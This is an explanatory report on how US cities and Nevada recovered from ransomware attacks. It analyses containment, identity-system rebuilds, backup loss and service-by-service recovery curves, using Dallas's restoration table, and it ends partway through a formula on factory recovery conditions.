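# What municipal ransomware recoveries reveal about cities' resilience to compromised automation

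## How ransomware disables a city's automated services

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files or machines so that the attacker can demand payment for the key that unlocks them. Gangs often copy the files first and threaten to publish them as well. Local governments are regular victims. Governing's *What Do Ransomware Attacks Truly Cost?* (2026) rates an attack as more likely for a state or local government than almost any other major emergency.

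A ransomware attack can leave a city with compromised automation, meaning automated systems that their operators can no longer trust because the systems are encrypted, altered or possibly under an intruder's control. Cities can't easily learn in advance how public services would cope, because a full test would mean shutting down systems that residents depend on. Ransomware has shut down such systems anyway, and many of the affected cities have had to explain publicly which services stopped, which continued and how long repairs took.

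### What a city runs on computers

Residents mostly notice disruptions to payments and paperwork. Scientific American's *Urban Bungle* recounts that when ransomware struck Atlanta in March 2018, the water department could not take payments online or by telephone, and the finance department could not issue business licences through its web page. The municipal court could not process ticket payments even in person and had to reschedule some hearings. Cleveland's municipal court fared worse in early 2025. According to Heaton (2026) in *AI in Local Government*, the court closed completely for a week, background checks stopped, and normal operations did not resume for more than three weeks.

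A city's back-office systems handle payroll, permits, personnel files and road crews' schedules. An attack in California in August 2026 reached finance, human resources, public works and emergency dispatch, according to IANS's *Cyberattacks Disrupt Local Governments Across Four States* (2026). Dispatch centres rely on computer-aided dispatch (CAD), software that logs emergency calls, recommends units and sends them the details.

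A city's office systems are the servers, accounts and computers that handle records, payments, email and case files. Its control systems, also called operational technology, are the computers that monitor and operate physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Many of these are programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that can, for example, read a sensor and start a pump when a tank runs low. A city can lose its office systems and still deliver water. In July 2025, an attack forced Eswatini's water company to suspend digital payments but had no apparent effect on supply, according to Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2025).

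A city's office and plant systems could run on entirely separate networks, but there are good reasons to connect them. Water meters that report by radio are only useful if the readings reach the billing software, managers want to see tank levels on their office screens, and outside contractors want to service equipment without driving to the plant. A small city may also have one technician and one network for everything. These connections mean that an intruder who enters through an office computer may be able to reach the plant's systems. Segmentation, which means dividing a network so that traffic passes between its parts only where someone has allowed it, limits that access, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) recommends it for this purpose.

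### The course of an attack

Ransomware attacks often begin when an intruder logs in with an employee's stolen password. Since December 2024, Minnesota has required its public bodies to report cyber incidents to the state. In the first year, 58% of the reports included a compromised account or password, according to Minnesota IT Services' *Cybersecurity Incident Report* (2026), though few of those incidents involved ransomware. Other intruders use a deceptive email or a flaw in software that nobody has updated.

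Intruders rarely encrypt a city's files as soon as they break in. The time between entry and encryption or discovery, called the dwell time, can last hours or weeks, and intruders use it to look for accounts with wider powers. The most valuable target is the identity system, the central directory that determines which accounts may log in to which machines. In many cities this is Microsoft's Active Directory. An intruder with full control of it can open nearly any machine that relies on it. Jake Williams, a security specialist, told Scientific American that the software used in the Atlanta attack spread to multiple computers before locking any of them, which gave the victim more reason to pay.

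Before encrypting a city's machines, attackers usually steal data and sabotage backups. Copies of personnel or police files let a gang keep pressuring a city that restores its machines without the gang's help, and a city with good backups has less need of the decryption key. In a survey reported in Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in State and Local Government 2024* (2024), 99% of the state and local bodies hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and about half of those attempts succeeded. The survey is two years old and relies on what victims chose to tell a security vendor, so the exact shares deserve some caution, but a figure of 99% leaves little doubt that attackers deliberately target backups.

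The attackers then encrypt the city's files, and staff often discover this at the start of a working day. Atlanta's city auditor logged on one morning to find black rectangles in place of some icons and "imsorry" added to file names. The ransom note gave the city seven days to pay about $51,000 in bitcoin. Demands of that order are still common. The median demand on government bodies in the first half of 2026 was $100,000, according to figures from Comparitech, a consumer-security firm that tracks ransomware, reported by TechNewsWorld (2026). Recovery can cost far more than the ransom. *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, says Atlanta spent around $17 million on its recovery.

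### Encryption and the city's own shutdown

A service can stop because the attacker has encrypted the server it runs on or because the city has switched that server off as a precaution. The city's shutdown often takes down more than the encryption does, mainly because technicians on the first morning can see which machines show a ransom note but not which others the intruder has entered or whether the encryption is still spreading. Cutting off the whole network is the only measure that works without this information.

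Topping (2026), in *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack*, reports that staff in Fort Scott, a small city in Kansas, detected the attack at about 7:45 a.m. on 18 August 2026. They isolated the first affected machine, shut down the core network and then checked that the public safety systems were working. City Hall closed. Computers at the golf course, the airport and the freshwater facility also went down because the network was flat, with no internal divisions that would have let staff disconnect one site and keep the others running. The police and industrial control systems, which were on separate networks, kept running. The city had restored everything by 23 August.

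Suisun City, California, which has about 30,000 residents, shut down its entire IT network on 7 August 2026 to contain the malicious software and preserve evidence for a federal investigation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Suisan [sic] City, California, Responds to Cyber Incident Amid Wave of US Local Government Attacks* (2026). City Hall closed to the public, and every department lost its online services. Focal News' *Bay Area Cities Hit by Ransomware as Hackers Target Public Agencies* (2026) reported that the city was still recovering in late November. Lancaster, Ohio, took its computers offline on 6 August after ransomware alerts. This delayed card payments but did not directly affect the 911, water, wastewater or phone systems. Topping's *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline* (2026) reported that recovery was incomplete three weeks later. Saint Paul,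 Minnesota, had also taken its systems offline in 2025, on a larger scale.

An attack can disable services whose own servers are untouched, because they depend on shared systems. Clerks cannot use a permit program if the directory that logs them in is off, and desk phones that run over the city network stop working when the network is down. Sophos put the average share of computers affected in an attack on a state or local body at 56%. If that is roughly right, a city that shuts down everything also idles a large minority of machines that the attackers never harmed.

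The shutdown can still be justified because it may save the last good backups. A machine that was only switched off can also return to service once someone has checked it, whereas an encrypted one needs rebuilding or a key. It is nearly impossible to establish how much damage a particular shutdown prevented, because nobody can observe how the attack would have continued without it. Some shutdowns are purely precautionary. Atlanta turned off its airport's wireless network and its online form for service requests, and both were back within two weeks, while the city still could not take water payments online.

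### Cleaning up and carrying on

Responders call disconnecting machines or networks containment. The next step is eradication, which means removing the intruder's software, accounts and hidden ways back in. Responders can easily stop too early. During Fort Scott's response, an antivirus fault connected with a Microsoft update left some computers partially infected until staff found and patched the fault. A city that reconnects a partially infected computer risks restarting the attack.

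According to Comparitech, victims then restore their data from backups, pay for the key or rebuild from scratch. Backups are the best option, but they have two weaknesses. They don't include anything added since the last surviving copy, which is why two Fort Scott computers lost about a week of data. A copy made during the dwell time may also contain the intruder's tools. Paying has a similar weakness, because the key unlocks the files but doesn't remove the intruder. The identity system is the hardest part to recover. If an intruder has controlled it, the city has to assume that the intruder knows every password and that any account might be fake. A freshly restored server that relies on the old directory is no safer than that directory.

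The public still expects service during an outage. Manual fallback means delivering a service by hand, on paper or by voice while its automation is down. Fort Scott collected payments through a drop box, and the neighbouring Solano County dispatch centre took Suisun City's emergency calls. Once the systems return, a city has a backlog of paper records to enter and unfinished work to complete. Cleveland's court, for example, had dozens of trials to reschedule.

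### What ransomware can stand in for

Just after a ransomware attack, city staff do not know which machines are compromised. They have to decide which systems to disconnect, find a way to work without them, and confirm that each one is clean before relying on it again. Any operator whose automation has been compromised faces much the same problems, regardless of the attacker or motive, so cities' experience should apply to other kinds of intrusion.

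Recovery from ransomware can start at a definite hour because a gang that wants a ransom has to make itself known to its victim. Other attacks may not give cities this clear starting point, since intruders with other aims have every reason to stay hidden. ITIF describes many state-backed operations as seeking stealth and lasting access rather than immediate damage. It cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that embedded itself in American energy, water and transport systems. If an intruder silently altered a plant's readings, the operators might not know they had anything to recover from.

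Ransomware gangs usually want money, and breaking a pump earns them nothing. Other attackers do target equipment. Connolly (2026) reports in *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* that dozens of municipal water, wastewater and energy facilities in at least 12 American states faced cyberattacks that quarter. On 30 July the FBI warned that attackers were targeting logic controllers exposed to the internet. Nobody has established who was responsible, though Connolly regards Iran as the prime suspect. Ransomware cases are therefore much better evidence about offices and dispatch rooms than about plants whose controllers attackers set out to disrupt.

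Ransomware is probably easier to discover than other compromises of a city's automation and probably does less physical damage, so in those respects its recovery times are likely a minimum. It is less clear that ransomware is milder for data, since ransomware gangs try to destroy backups and encrypt as much as they can reach, and a spy who wants to stay unnoticed would do neither.

### How often it happens

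The public may not learn of an attack that is obvious to the city. Fort Scott told residents about computer and phone problems on the day of its attack, but did not publicly mention ransomware until two weeks later. Cocoa, Florida, announced "ongoing technical issues" in February 2026 after losing utility payments. A gang called Inc then claimed to have stolen the city's files. When Comparitech reported this in *Cybercriminals say they hacked Cocoa, FL local government* (2026), the city had not acknowledged the claim and Comparitech could not verify it.

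Comparitech, which keeps the most regular count of attacks on governments, often has to deal with cases like Cocoa's. It counts both the attacks that victims have confirmed and those that gangs claim on their leak sites, where they name victims and post stolen data. Comparitech's *Q1 - Q3 ransomware roundup* (2025) lists 276 attacks on government bodies worldwide from January to September 2025, 147 of them confirmed. Its *Ransomware roundup* (2026) adds 95 for the last quarter, bringing the year's total to about 370. There were 187 in the first half of 2026, according to figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Agencies Falling Victim to Ransomware Daily, Warns Study* (2026), and another 132 in the third quarter.

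Kobie (2026), in *'No government entity, large or small, previously targeted or not, is immune'*, reported that last figure as a 91% rise on the same quarter a year earlier, to 1.4 attacks a day. The rise looks large partly because the summer of 2025 was a low point after two quarters of decline. Attacks in the first nine months of the year rose from 276 in 2025 to 319 in 2026, or about 16%.

These totals cover every level of government in every country, not just cities, and the list for early 2026 includes a state-owned agricultural bank in South Africa. The United States accounted for 31% of the attacks in the first half of 2026, or about 58. Some claimed attacks may be exaggerated or false, and others are never counted. The 2025 end-of-year edition of Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* acknowledges that a victim that pays quickly and makes no announcement can "fall under the radar".

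Minnesota offers the best measure of how many attacks go uncounted. In the first year of its reporting law, the state received six reports of ransomware, while its own monitoring of news, threat intelligence and criminal websites found nearly 70 events, more than 40 of them involving local governments or schools. Minnesota IT Services suggests that some bodies did not know about the law, lacked the staff to file a report or feared for their reputation. The state's figures aren't directly comparable with those of Comparitech, which counts schools separately, and some of the nearly 70 events may be gangs' unproven claims. Even so, more than 40 events in a year is high for a state with under 2% of the country's people, given a national figure of about 58 for half a year. The true number of attacks on American local governments is probably well above any published count.

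## How recovery time is measured: Dallas, service by service

Fort Scott had everything working again after five days, and Lancaster was still recovering after three weeks. Statements like these are hard to compare because a city can call itself restored when its servers are running, when staff can log in or when residents get normal service, and it often doesn't say which it means. Dallas, Texas, published enough detail after its attack in May 2023 to show how much the recovery time depends on the definition.

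### The attack on Dallas

Dallas is the ninth-largest city in the United States and runs more than 860 applications for over 40 departments. *The City of Dallas Ransomware Incident*, the city's after-action report (City of Dallas, 2023), describes how a gang called Royal entered the network on 7 April 2023 through a service account, a login meant for software rather than a person. Over the next 26 days, the gang copied about 1.17 terabytes of data and set up remote connections for later use. It began encrypting servers at 2:04 a.m. on Wednesday 3 May. Security staff noticed a possible attack 50 minutes later, but the ransomware kept running somewhere in the network until 5:58 a.m. the next day.

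The attack damaged 230 servers and 1,168 workstations. It disrupted every department, partly because staff took other servers offline as a precaution, as the city's security chief explained at a council briefing covered in Government Technology's *Dallas CIO Reveals Details on Ransomware Attack and Response*. The council approved up to $8.5 million for the response, including letters and identity protection for people whose data the gang may have exposed (30,253 by the city's count).

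### The recovery curve

A recovery curve plots the share of affected services that are working, Q(t), against the number of days since the attack, t. Q is 1 when everything works and 0 when nothing does. Engineers use such curves to study storm damage to power grids, and Kott and Linkov (2021), in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*, applied the same idea to cyberattacks. The loss over a period of T days is the area between the curve and the line for full service:

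L(T) = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − Q(t)) dt

The loss is measured in days. A city that loses every service for 10 days has a loss of 10 days, and so does a city that loses half its services for 20 days.

If each service is either up or down, the loss equals the average outage per service in days. Each of the N services lowers Q by 1/N while it is down, so a 12-day outage adds 12/N to the area, and the total area is the sum of all outage days divided by N. Services still down at day T count as T days. *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017) gives a more general version for power grids, in which each part of the system has its own weight and the loss is the weighted sum of the repair times.

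Kott and Linkov also divide the area under the curve by the length of the period to get a score between 0 and 1, but they note that researchers still have to work out how to quantify "functionality". For a city, the easiest approach is to count services, which a table in the Dallas report makes possible.

### The Dallas table

The table gives each service a date and a colour. Green means the service has passed its tests and returned to production, yellow means it is complete but still in testing, and white means technicians are still building it. The table has 68 rows for services. Two of them cover the program Virtual Viewer, one in testing and one in production, so merging them leaves 67 services. A library reservation service also appears twice, and the building department has two rows with almost the same name, one in production since 9 May and one still in testing on 13 June. Merging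 those rows as well would barely change the results.

With 3 May as day 0, the green rows give this curve:

| Date in 2023 | Day | Services back in production | Share of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 2 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 May | 7 | 5 | 7% |
| 17 May | 14 | 22 | 33% |
| 22 May | 19 | 30 | 45% |
| 25 May | 22 | 35 | 52% |
| 31 May | 28 | 42 | 63% |
| 9 June | 37 | 49 | 73% |
| 13 June | 41 | 54 | 81% |

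Dallas restored services at a fairly even pace after a slow first week. It brought back 22 in the first two weeks, 20 in the next two, and 12 in the 13 days after that.

The "Date Restored" column is misleading for 13 of the services. They are dated 13 June, when the list ends, but ten were still in testing (marked yellow) and three were under construction (white). By that date, 81% of services were in production, or 96% if those in testing are included. A reader who went by the dates alone would conclude that Dallas had restored everything in 41 days.

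The 67 services lost 1,626 days up to day 41, an average outage of 24.3 days. This understates the true average because it treats the 13 services still down as if they had all returned on day 41. The city told its council on 1 September that it had restored its services. If all 13 had taken until then, the average would be about 40 days, so the true figure is probably between 24 and 40. Half the services were back by day 22. This median is the safer figure to compare with other cities because it doesn't depend on when the last 13 returned.

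The score that Kott and Linkov describe is even more sensitive to the cut-off. Dallas's affected services kept about 10% of their working time over the first 14 days and 41% over the first 41 days. Two cities' scores are therefore comparable only if they cover periods of the same length.

The dates are probably accurate to within a few days. They all fall on weekdays, although the city's teams worked around the clock, and eight services share Monday 22 May. This suggests that many of the dates record when somebody signed off a service or updated the list. The calculation also assumes that every service failed completely on 3 May. That is roughly right for a city that was shutting down its own servers, but we can't confirm it from the table. The list is also incomplete. Elsewhere, the report names fax, fire-station alerting and surveillance cameras among the major affected services, but none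 of them has a row under its own name.

### How Dallas could be 73% and 90% restored

In early June the city announced that it was "more than 90% restored", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The briefing slides in the City of Dallas' *After Action Review Report (AAR) of May 3rd Ransomware Incident* (2023) give 9 June as the date by which restoration had passed 90%. The table shows 49 of 67 services (73%) in production on that date.

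The city did not explain what its percentage was a share of, and press coverage didn't settle the matter. Government Technology referred to 90% of "the network" in one place and of "systems" in another. The city's own documents contain several possible denominators, and they give very different answers for 9 June:

| Denominator | Not yet restored on 9 June | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| 67 services in the restoration table | 18 | 73% |
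| About 100 technology and business services | 18, if all unlisted services were working | 82% |
| About 860 applications | 18, if each listed service is one application | 98% |
| About 14,000 machines | At most the 1,398 damaged ones | At least 90% |

The ransomware damaged only one in ten of Dallas's machines, so the city could have claimed 90% before repairing anything by counting all of them. There is no evidence that it calculated its figure this way, but the table and the announcement can both be correct if they count different things.

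The percentage of affected services restored is a better measure of recovery than the percentage of all city systems that are working. The second figure depends on how far the attack spread as well as how quickly the city repaired the damage, so a city with a small infection will appear to recover fast even if its repairs are slow.

The final version of the after-action report, from 20 September, claims a restoration rate of more than 90% "within an 18-day period". But by 21 May, 18 days after the attack, only 22 of the 67 services (33%) were back in production. The claim does fit the most urgent services, which the city put in the first of six restoration phases. Of those 12 services, 11 (92%) had returned by 15 May, and the last, the court management system, came back on 26 May. The same passage mentions "essential systems", so the city may have meant this group, but as written the claim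 contradicts both the table and the slides.

The City of Dallas later revised its June statement, raising the figure to "more than 97 percent". The revised statement, still on the city's news site, describes library staff tracking borrowed items by hand because their reservation system was offline.

### When dispatch came back

A single service can also have several restoration dates. Emergency dispatch was the city's top priority, and technicians started rebuilding its computer-aided dispatch (CAD) servers at noon on the day of the attack. The restoration table marks CAD green on 5 May, but the city's June statement puts "systems back online" on 6 May, with CAD functions returning shortly afterwards. According to the main text of the after-action report, CAD had regained only basic functions, with manual dispatch, by the end of 8 May. Automated dispatch for police and fire returned on 10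 May according to the table, while the main text gives 11 May for full automation.

The City of Dallas's running log helps explain the differences. On the afternoon of 8 May, dispatchers were still sending crews out by phone and radio while technicians tested the call-routing server and some 1,900 mobile devices used by police and firefighters. The police began receiving automated dispatches that day. The fire department had to wait until technicians had cleaned the computers in its vehicles, which they could do only when crews weren't out on calls. By 10 May they had finished the vehicles at 22 stations. Dallas has 58 fire stations, according to the City of Dallas' *Technology Accountability Report* (2023), so the department expected to have automated dispatch at well under half of them on the day the table marks it as restored.

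Most of these dates probably describe different parts of the same job. A server can be running before dispatchers can enter calls on it, and dispatchers can enter calls before the details reach a fire engine automatically. Dallas recovered dispatch in two to eight days, depending on which part is counted. Recovery time runs from the loss of a named service to its return to normal production, so dispatch took eight days. The choice of date hardly affects the average for 67 services, but it could easily reverse a comparison between two cities' dispatch centres.

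Other services had similar gaps between restoring the software and restoring the service. The city's system for residents' requests was back on 15 May, according to the table, but the log dates the return of the public app and website for making them to 18 May. The court management system returned on 26 May. The municipal court reopened four days later, after an upgrade the city had planned before the attack, and most hearings resumed on 1 June. Trials and jury duty were to restart later.

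Services can also fail again. The city's building department was taking permit payments by 9 May, lost that ability on 16 May and regained it the next day. The table lists the department's system as back in production on 9 May but doesn't record the later failure. Each row has only one date, so a curve based on the table can only rise. A curve based on daily checks would show such relapses.

### Staff hours per machine

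By 31 July, the city had spent 39,590 staff hours on the response, or about 28 hours for each of the 1,398 damaged machines. Including contractors' 1,671 hours raises the average to just under 30. The city retired more than 100 of the 230 damaged servers because they were outdated or no longer needed. Excluding 100 of these servers, the average is about 30 hours of city staff time for each machine that returned to use.

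This average covers the whole response, not just the time a technician spent at each machine. The hours include removing computers from fire stations, rebuilding shared infrastructure and watching the network for further trouble. The IT department documented only 14,158 of those hours, or about 10 per machine. The average also hides the difference between a desktop computer, which technicians can wipe and reload from a standard image, and a server with its own database and settings.

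The documented hours are a poor guide to how long a recovery takes. Dallas had about 200 IT staff, so the department's documented time comes to roughly 71 hours each, less than two working weeks, yet half of the listed services took three weeks or more to recover. The department may have worked more hours than it documented, and its staff had other duties, but a lack of labour probably doesn't fully explain the delay.

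### What the curve leaves out

Emergency dispatch and the software for GED testing, a high-school equivalency exam, each count for one sixty-seventh of the Dallas curve, but the city clearly didn't consider them equally important. Its 12 first-phase services were out for an average of 9 days, and the other 55 for about 28 days up to the cut-off. If each first-phase service counted ten times as much as any other, the average outage would fall from 24 days to 15. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) similarly builds the defender's priorities into its measure. Choosing the weights is difficult. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and a city that picked its weights after an attack could make almost any recovery look good by favouring whatever came back first. Weights set in advance would be more convincing.

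The area also doesn't show the order of events. *6G Resilience* (2025) points out that two different recoveries can have the same area. If Dallas had restored nothing for 24 days and then everything at once, its loss would have been almost the same, but its dispatchers would have spent more than three weeks without CAD. The curve shows the difference, which is a good reason to publish the dates as well as the average.

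Treating each service as either up or down ignores manual fallbacks. Dallas continued to answer 911 calls while CAD was down. Its libraries could lend books but couldn't check them back in, and its court could accept payments only by post and didn't process them until it reopened. A curve could count these fallbacks as partial service. If every fallback had delivered half the normal service, the loss would have been 12 days instead of 24. But nobody has measured how good the fallbacks were, and any measure would have to account for errors and delays as well as the number of residents served.

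A service can also be officially restored before its users notice much improvement. Permit staff had their main system back by 9 May, but they also relied on shared drives and zoning maps to review plans. The drives were still being tested on 13 June, and the maps were back only in limited form by 27 June. The Dallas Observer's *Problems Continue Even With Ransomware Attack Restoration Nearly Complete* reported that some 870 permits were waiting for approval at the end of June, and quoted a city spokesperson as saying that restoration was 97% complete.

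The library catalogue came back on 23 June, day 51. Bailey (2023) reported in the Dallas Morning News article *Dallas library online catalog restored almost two months after ransomware attack* that the libraries' public computers were still down and that the library was looking for volunteers to help reshelve thousands of items.

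## The steps of a rebuild and where the weeks go

Half of Dallas's listed services took three weeks or more to return. Much of that time was probably spent waiting, because the jobs in a rebuild depend on one another. The table gives the main steps in rough order.

| Step | What it needs | What can run alongside it | What has to wait for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Authority to disconnect systems, and a way to communicate without them | Saving evidence, starting manual services | Everything below |
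| Investigation | Logs, copies of affected machines, forensic specialists | Planning, preparing clean equipment | The choice of a backup |
| Eradication | A list of the intruder's tools, accounts and ways back in | Work on machines the intruder never reached | Reconnecting any affected machine |
| Rebuilding the identity system | Clean administrator computers, a way to verify each employee | Copying data to isolated storage | Staff logins and most applications |
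| Restoring data | A trustworthy copy and a clean server to hold it | Work on desktops and laptops | Tests of each application |
| Reimaging devices (wiping them and loading a standard setup) | Technicians with access to each machine | Restoring data | Normal work by staff |
| Checking | Employees who know what correct results look like | Checks on unrelated services | Return to production |
| Reconnecting | Evidence that satisfies the city and its partners | Monitoring for new signs of intrusion | Normal service for residents |

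Project planners call the longest chain of dependent jobs the critical path. If step i takes dᵢ days and can't start until every step in the set P(i) is complete, it finishes on day

Fᵢ = dᵢ + max Fⱼ, where j runs over the steps in P(i).

Suppose a permit system needs a rebuilt login directory, which takes 10 days, and restored data, which takes 6 days and can happen at the same time. Testing then takes 5 days, so the system returns on day 15. Restoring the data in 3 days would not bring the system back sooner. If the attackers had deleted the backups and recovering the data took 14 days, the system would return on day 19, so 8 extra days of data recovery would delay it by 4 days. Mistakes can cause much longer delays. If testers find an intruder's account in the directory on day 14, technicians have to rebuild the directory and restart the tests, and the system returns on day 29.

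Two attacks in the summer of 2025 show how much the order of these steps matters. Nevada's state government lost backups but reported a full recovery in 28 days without paying a ransom. Saint Paul, Minnesota, which also didn't pay, kept its backups and shut down its network while the intruder was trying to encrypt its servers, but 86 days later it had restored only about three-quarters of its systems.

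### Nevada's 28 days

The attack on Nevada disrupted more than 60 agencies. The state published an after-action report that November, and The Nevada Independent's *Nevada didn't pay ransom in statewide cyberattack, spent $1.5M on response* summarizes its main findings. The later dates in this timeline come from running updates by 2 News, a local television station, and from *State Restores Brady Firearms Background Check System* by the governor's press secretary, Meny (2025).

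| Date in 2025 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | | An employee unknowingly downloads malware that installs a backdoor, a hidden way into the system |
| Late June | | The malware is gone, but the backdoor still works |
| 5 August | | The intruder installs software that records a user's screen and keystrokes |
| 24 August | 1 | After deleting backups, the intruder encrypts the state's machines, and officials rank services for recovery |
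| 26 August | 3 | The state hires Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate |
| About 27 August | 4 | Officials complete a phased recovery plan |
| 12 September | 20 | About 90% of state websites are working |
| 14 September | 22 | Firearm background checks resume |
| 15 September | 23 | Employment background checks and the sex offender registry are back |
| 20 September | 28 | The recovery period ends |

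The state counts the day of the attack as day 1, so its day 28 is day 27 on the scale used for Dallas. Officials handled payroll separately from the rest of the recovery, which let them pay staff on time. The motor vehicle department closed its offices for more than a week. KUNR (2025), a public radio station, reported that residents still couldn't use the online portal for food and medical benefits on day 20, when the governor announced that 90% of websites were working.

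Fifty state employees logged 4,212 hours of overtime, at a cost of about $211,000. Outside firms charged just over $1.3 million, which the state's cyber insurance covered, according to SecurityWeek. The overtime averages 84 hours per person, or 21 hours a week. Tim Galluzi, the state's chief information officer, told legislators that staff had worked "18 to 20-plus hour days for weeks", according to The Nevada Independent's *Lawmakers air frustrations over Nevada cyberattack, approve projects to boost security* (2025). An 18-hour day includes 10 hours beyond a normal shift, so 84 hours would cover only about eight such days. Either a small group did most of the extra work or the paid overtime leaves out many of the hours worked.

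These totals also exclude regular hours, so they can't be compared with Dallas's 39,590 hours. They leave out the public's losses too. At the same hearing, Senator Robin Titus described constituents who couldn't start jobs because employers couldn't get background checks, and gun dealers who couldn't make sales.

### Shutting the intruder out

Containment can take minutes if technicians know what to disconnect. Galluzi says the design of Nevada's network let staff quickly cut off the affected virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical server), and that the network was disrupted for only two days. His account appears in a customer story by Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy that had updated the state's response plans and later helped write its after-action report, so the story's praise may be somewhat inflated.

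Saint Paul's containment took four days. The timeline in the city's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025) begins on 25 July, when monitoring software flagged unusual behaviour by privileged accounts on a backup server at the water utility. The city disabled the accounts and isolated the affected servers. The next day it confirmed that the intruder still had a foothold and hired an incident-response firm. On 27 July it cut off remote access for most staff. On 28 July the intruder tried to encrypt virtual servers, and the city shut down its whole network.

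Each of the first three measures covered less than the intruder could reach. The city's slides list the threat as "contained quickly" by the third day, which is hard to reconcile with a full shutdown on the fourth. The narrow response was still understandable, because on the first day the city had evidence of compromise in only a few accounts, and a shutdown would have stopped services across the city for what might have been a minor intrusion.

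Investigators then need to establish when the intruder arrived, because that date determines which backups are safe. In Nevada the intruder went undetected for 102 days. If investigators had traced the attack back only to the monitoring software that the intruder installed on 5 August, a July backup would have looked clean, even though it could have contained the backdoor from May.

Much of an investigation can run alongside the rebuild. Mandiant's investigation in Nevada took about two weeks, and the state had its recovery plan long before the investigation ended. Some investigative work can take far longer without delaying any service. According to the City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026), the intruder stole about 43 gigabytes of data. Identifying the 12,484 people whose details were in that data took until about the middle of 2026.

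Eradication fails when responders remove only the part of an intrusion they can see. In Nevada, before the ransomware ran, the removal of the malware in June left the backdoor in place for another two months. It's difficult to say how often such an oversight leads to reinfection during a rebuild. Chiu (2026), in *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery*, reviewed the literature on ransomware in manufacturing and found reinfection during recovery plausible but poorly documented in public.

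### Giving everyone a new password

Most applications can't be restored until the identity system is clean. The intruder in Nevada had reached a password vault, a server that stores the passwords for other systems, and retrieved the credentials of 26 accounts. State staff reset passwords, removed old accounts and unneeded permissions, and created new accounts for the most important systems. Administrator accounts have to be secured early, because an intruder who still controls one can undo the other resets.

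Nevada also stored its staff identities in a Microsoft cloud service that kept working while the state's own servers were down, so employees could still log in, send messages and coordinate the recovery. Galluzi told Info-Tech that without the service, the state would have been "absolutely dead in the water".

Saint Paul gave its employees new passwords in person. Remote resets would have been less work, but an intruder who can read staff email can also open a reset link, and a help desk can't be sure who is on the phone. A new password is also useless if the employee types it into a computer that is recording keystrokes, as at least one of Nevada's was. The city therefore combined an identity check, a password reset and a device scan in one visit. Smart Cities Dive reported that Mayor Melvin Carter compared it to changing the locks after closing the door.

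Planning for the event, called Operation Secure Saint Paul, began on 3 August. On 9 August staff filled an auditorium with reset stations, wired connections and scanning equipment. Nearly 1,000 employees came on the first day, 10 August, and more than 3,000 of about 3,500 had come by the end of the third day. The city later moved the operation to a room in City Hall for new hires and people who had missed it.

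The resets took three days, but they began 13 days after the shutdown. According to CBS News' *St. Paul officials say city systems will start coming online*, the mayor said that the city would start restoring systems soon after employees had been through the process. Most city services therefore had to wait for both the preparations and the resets. The city made exceptions for computers in police cars, which met the security requirements for reconnecting to dispatch by 5 August, and for payroll, which went out on 8 August. Restoring other departments in waves, each with its own resets, might have brought some services back sooner, but the city would have had to run clean and suspect accounts side by side.

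### Recovering data without the backups

With a good backup, technicians can copy the data onto a clean server and test it. When attackers have deleted the backups, staff have to search for surviving copies, check how complete each is, and perhaps re-enter records by hand. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, therefore advises state and local governments to keep backups separate from their main systems and to practise restoring them.

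Nevada still recovered about 90% of the affected data. Neither The Nevada Independent's account of the after-action report nor the state's later briefing explains how. According to the briefing, which the Nevada Governor's Technology Office (2026) prepared for the state's homeland security commission, the intruder tried to disrupt recovery by "deleting or degrading" backups. This wording suggests that some copies may have survived, at least in part.

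Nevada may have recovered data in one or more other ways after the deletion. Its agencies run many of their own systems, so some may have had separate copies or data on machines that the ransomware never reached. Data stored only in cloud services could also have escaped. Deleted backups may also be recoverable, because deletion often removes the record of where a file is and leaves its contents on the disk until something overwrites them. Chiu cites research on recovering individual files from storage devices this way. Since Nevada didn't pay the ransom, it presumably had no decryption key from the attackers.

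The 90% figure could refer to files, databases or total data volume, and these might give very different percentages. The state described the other 10% as still under its control and unnecessary for essential services, which could mean files that are still encrypted or files that nobody has had time to sort through.

We also can't tell how long the deletion delayed Nevada's recovery, because staff had to rebuild core platforms and secure accounts anyway, and data recovery may have run alongside that work. Nevada's 28-day recovery doesn't show that losing backups does little harm. Cameron Call, a technology executive quoted by SecurityWeek, thought the state had been lucky. If the missing 10% had included the benefits database, recovery might have taken far longer.

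Saint Paul avoided this problem because it had air-gapped backups, which are disconnected from the network, and clean copies from 25 July, three days before the shutdown.

### Devices, checks and reconnection

Technicians can work on devices while others restore data, but they have to get hold of every machine. On 1 August, Saint Paul's staff and the National Guard began installing new security software on the city's computers, and by 6 August they had covered 81% of them. The city required 95% coverage before it would fully restore services. A rule like this makes it less likely that a forgotten laptop will reinfect the network, but full recovery then has to wait for the machines that are hardest to find.

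Before a service returns, someone has to confirm that it is secure and that it works. A security team can scan a permit server for malware, but only permit staff are likely to notice that it is miscalculating a fee, and they are busy doing their jobs by hand. Nevada built checks into each stage of its recovery. Its technology office described the goal as restoring services "safely and verifiably", even if that took longer.

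Reconnection also depends on other organisations. Saint Paul had confirmed by 31 July that its Microsoft email and office software was clean, but partners such as Ramsey County reconnected their email only after 20 August, when the city sent them a statement of security signed by its incident-response firm. The city took 20 days to produce evidence that its partners would accept, even though the software may have needed no repair.

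### Restored data and a working operation

Chiu argues that a factory can rebuild all its servers and still be unable to make anything, because production also requires correct recipes, quality records, operators who can log in, and suppliers who can take orders. He therefore suggests that a factory first aim to resume the smallest production job it safely can, such as making one product on one line for 48 hours.

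He states the condition formally. Let M be the job, and let D(M) be everything it depends on, including people and suppliers. The factory can start M only if, for every d in D(M),

A(d) ≥ a_min, T(d) ≥ t_min, E(d) ≥ e_min and S(d) = approved.

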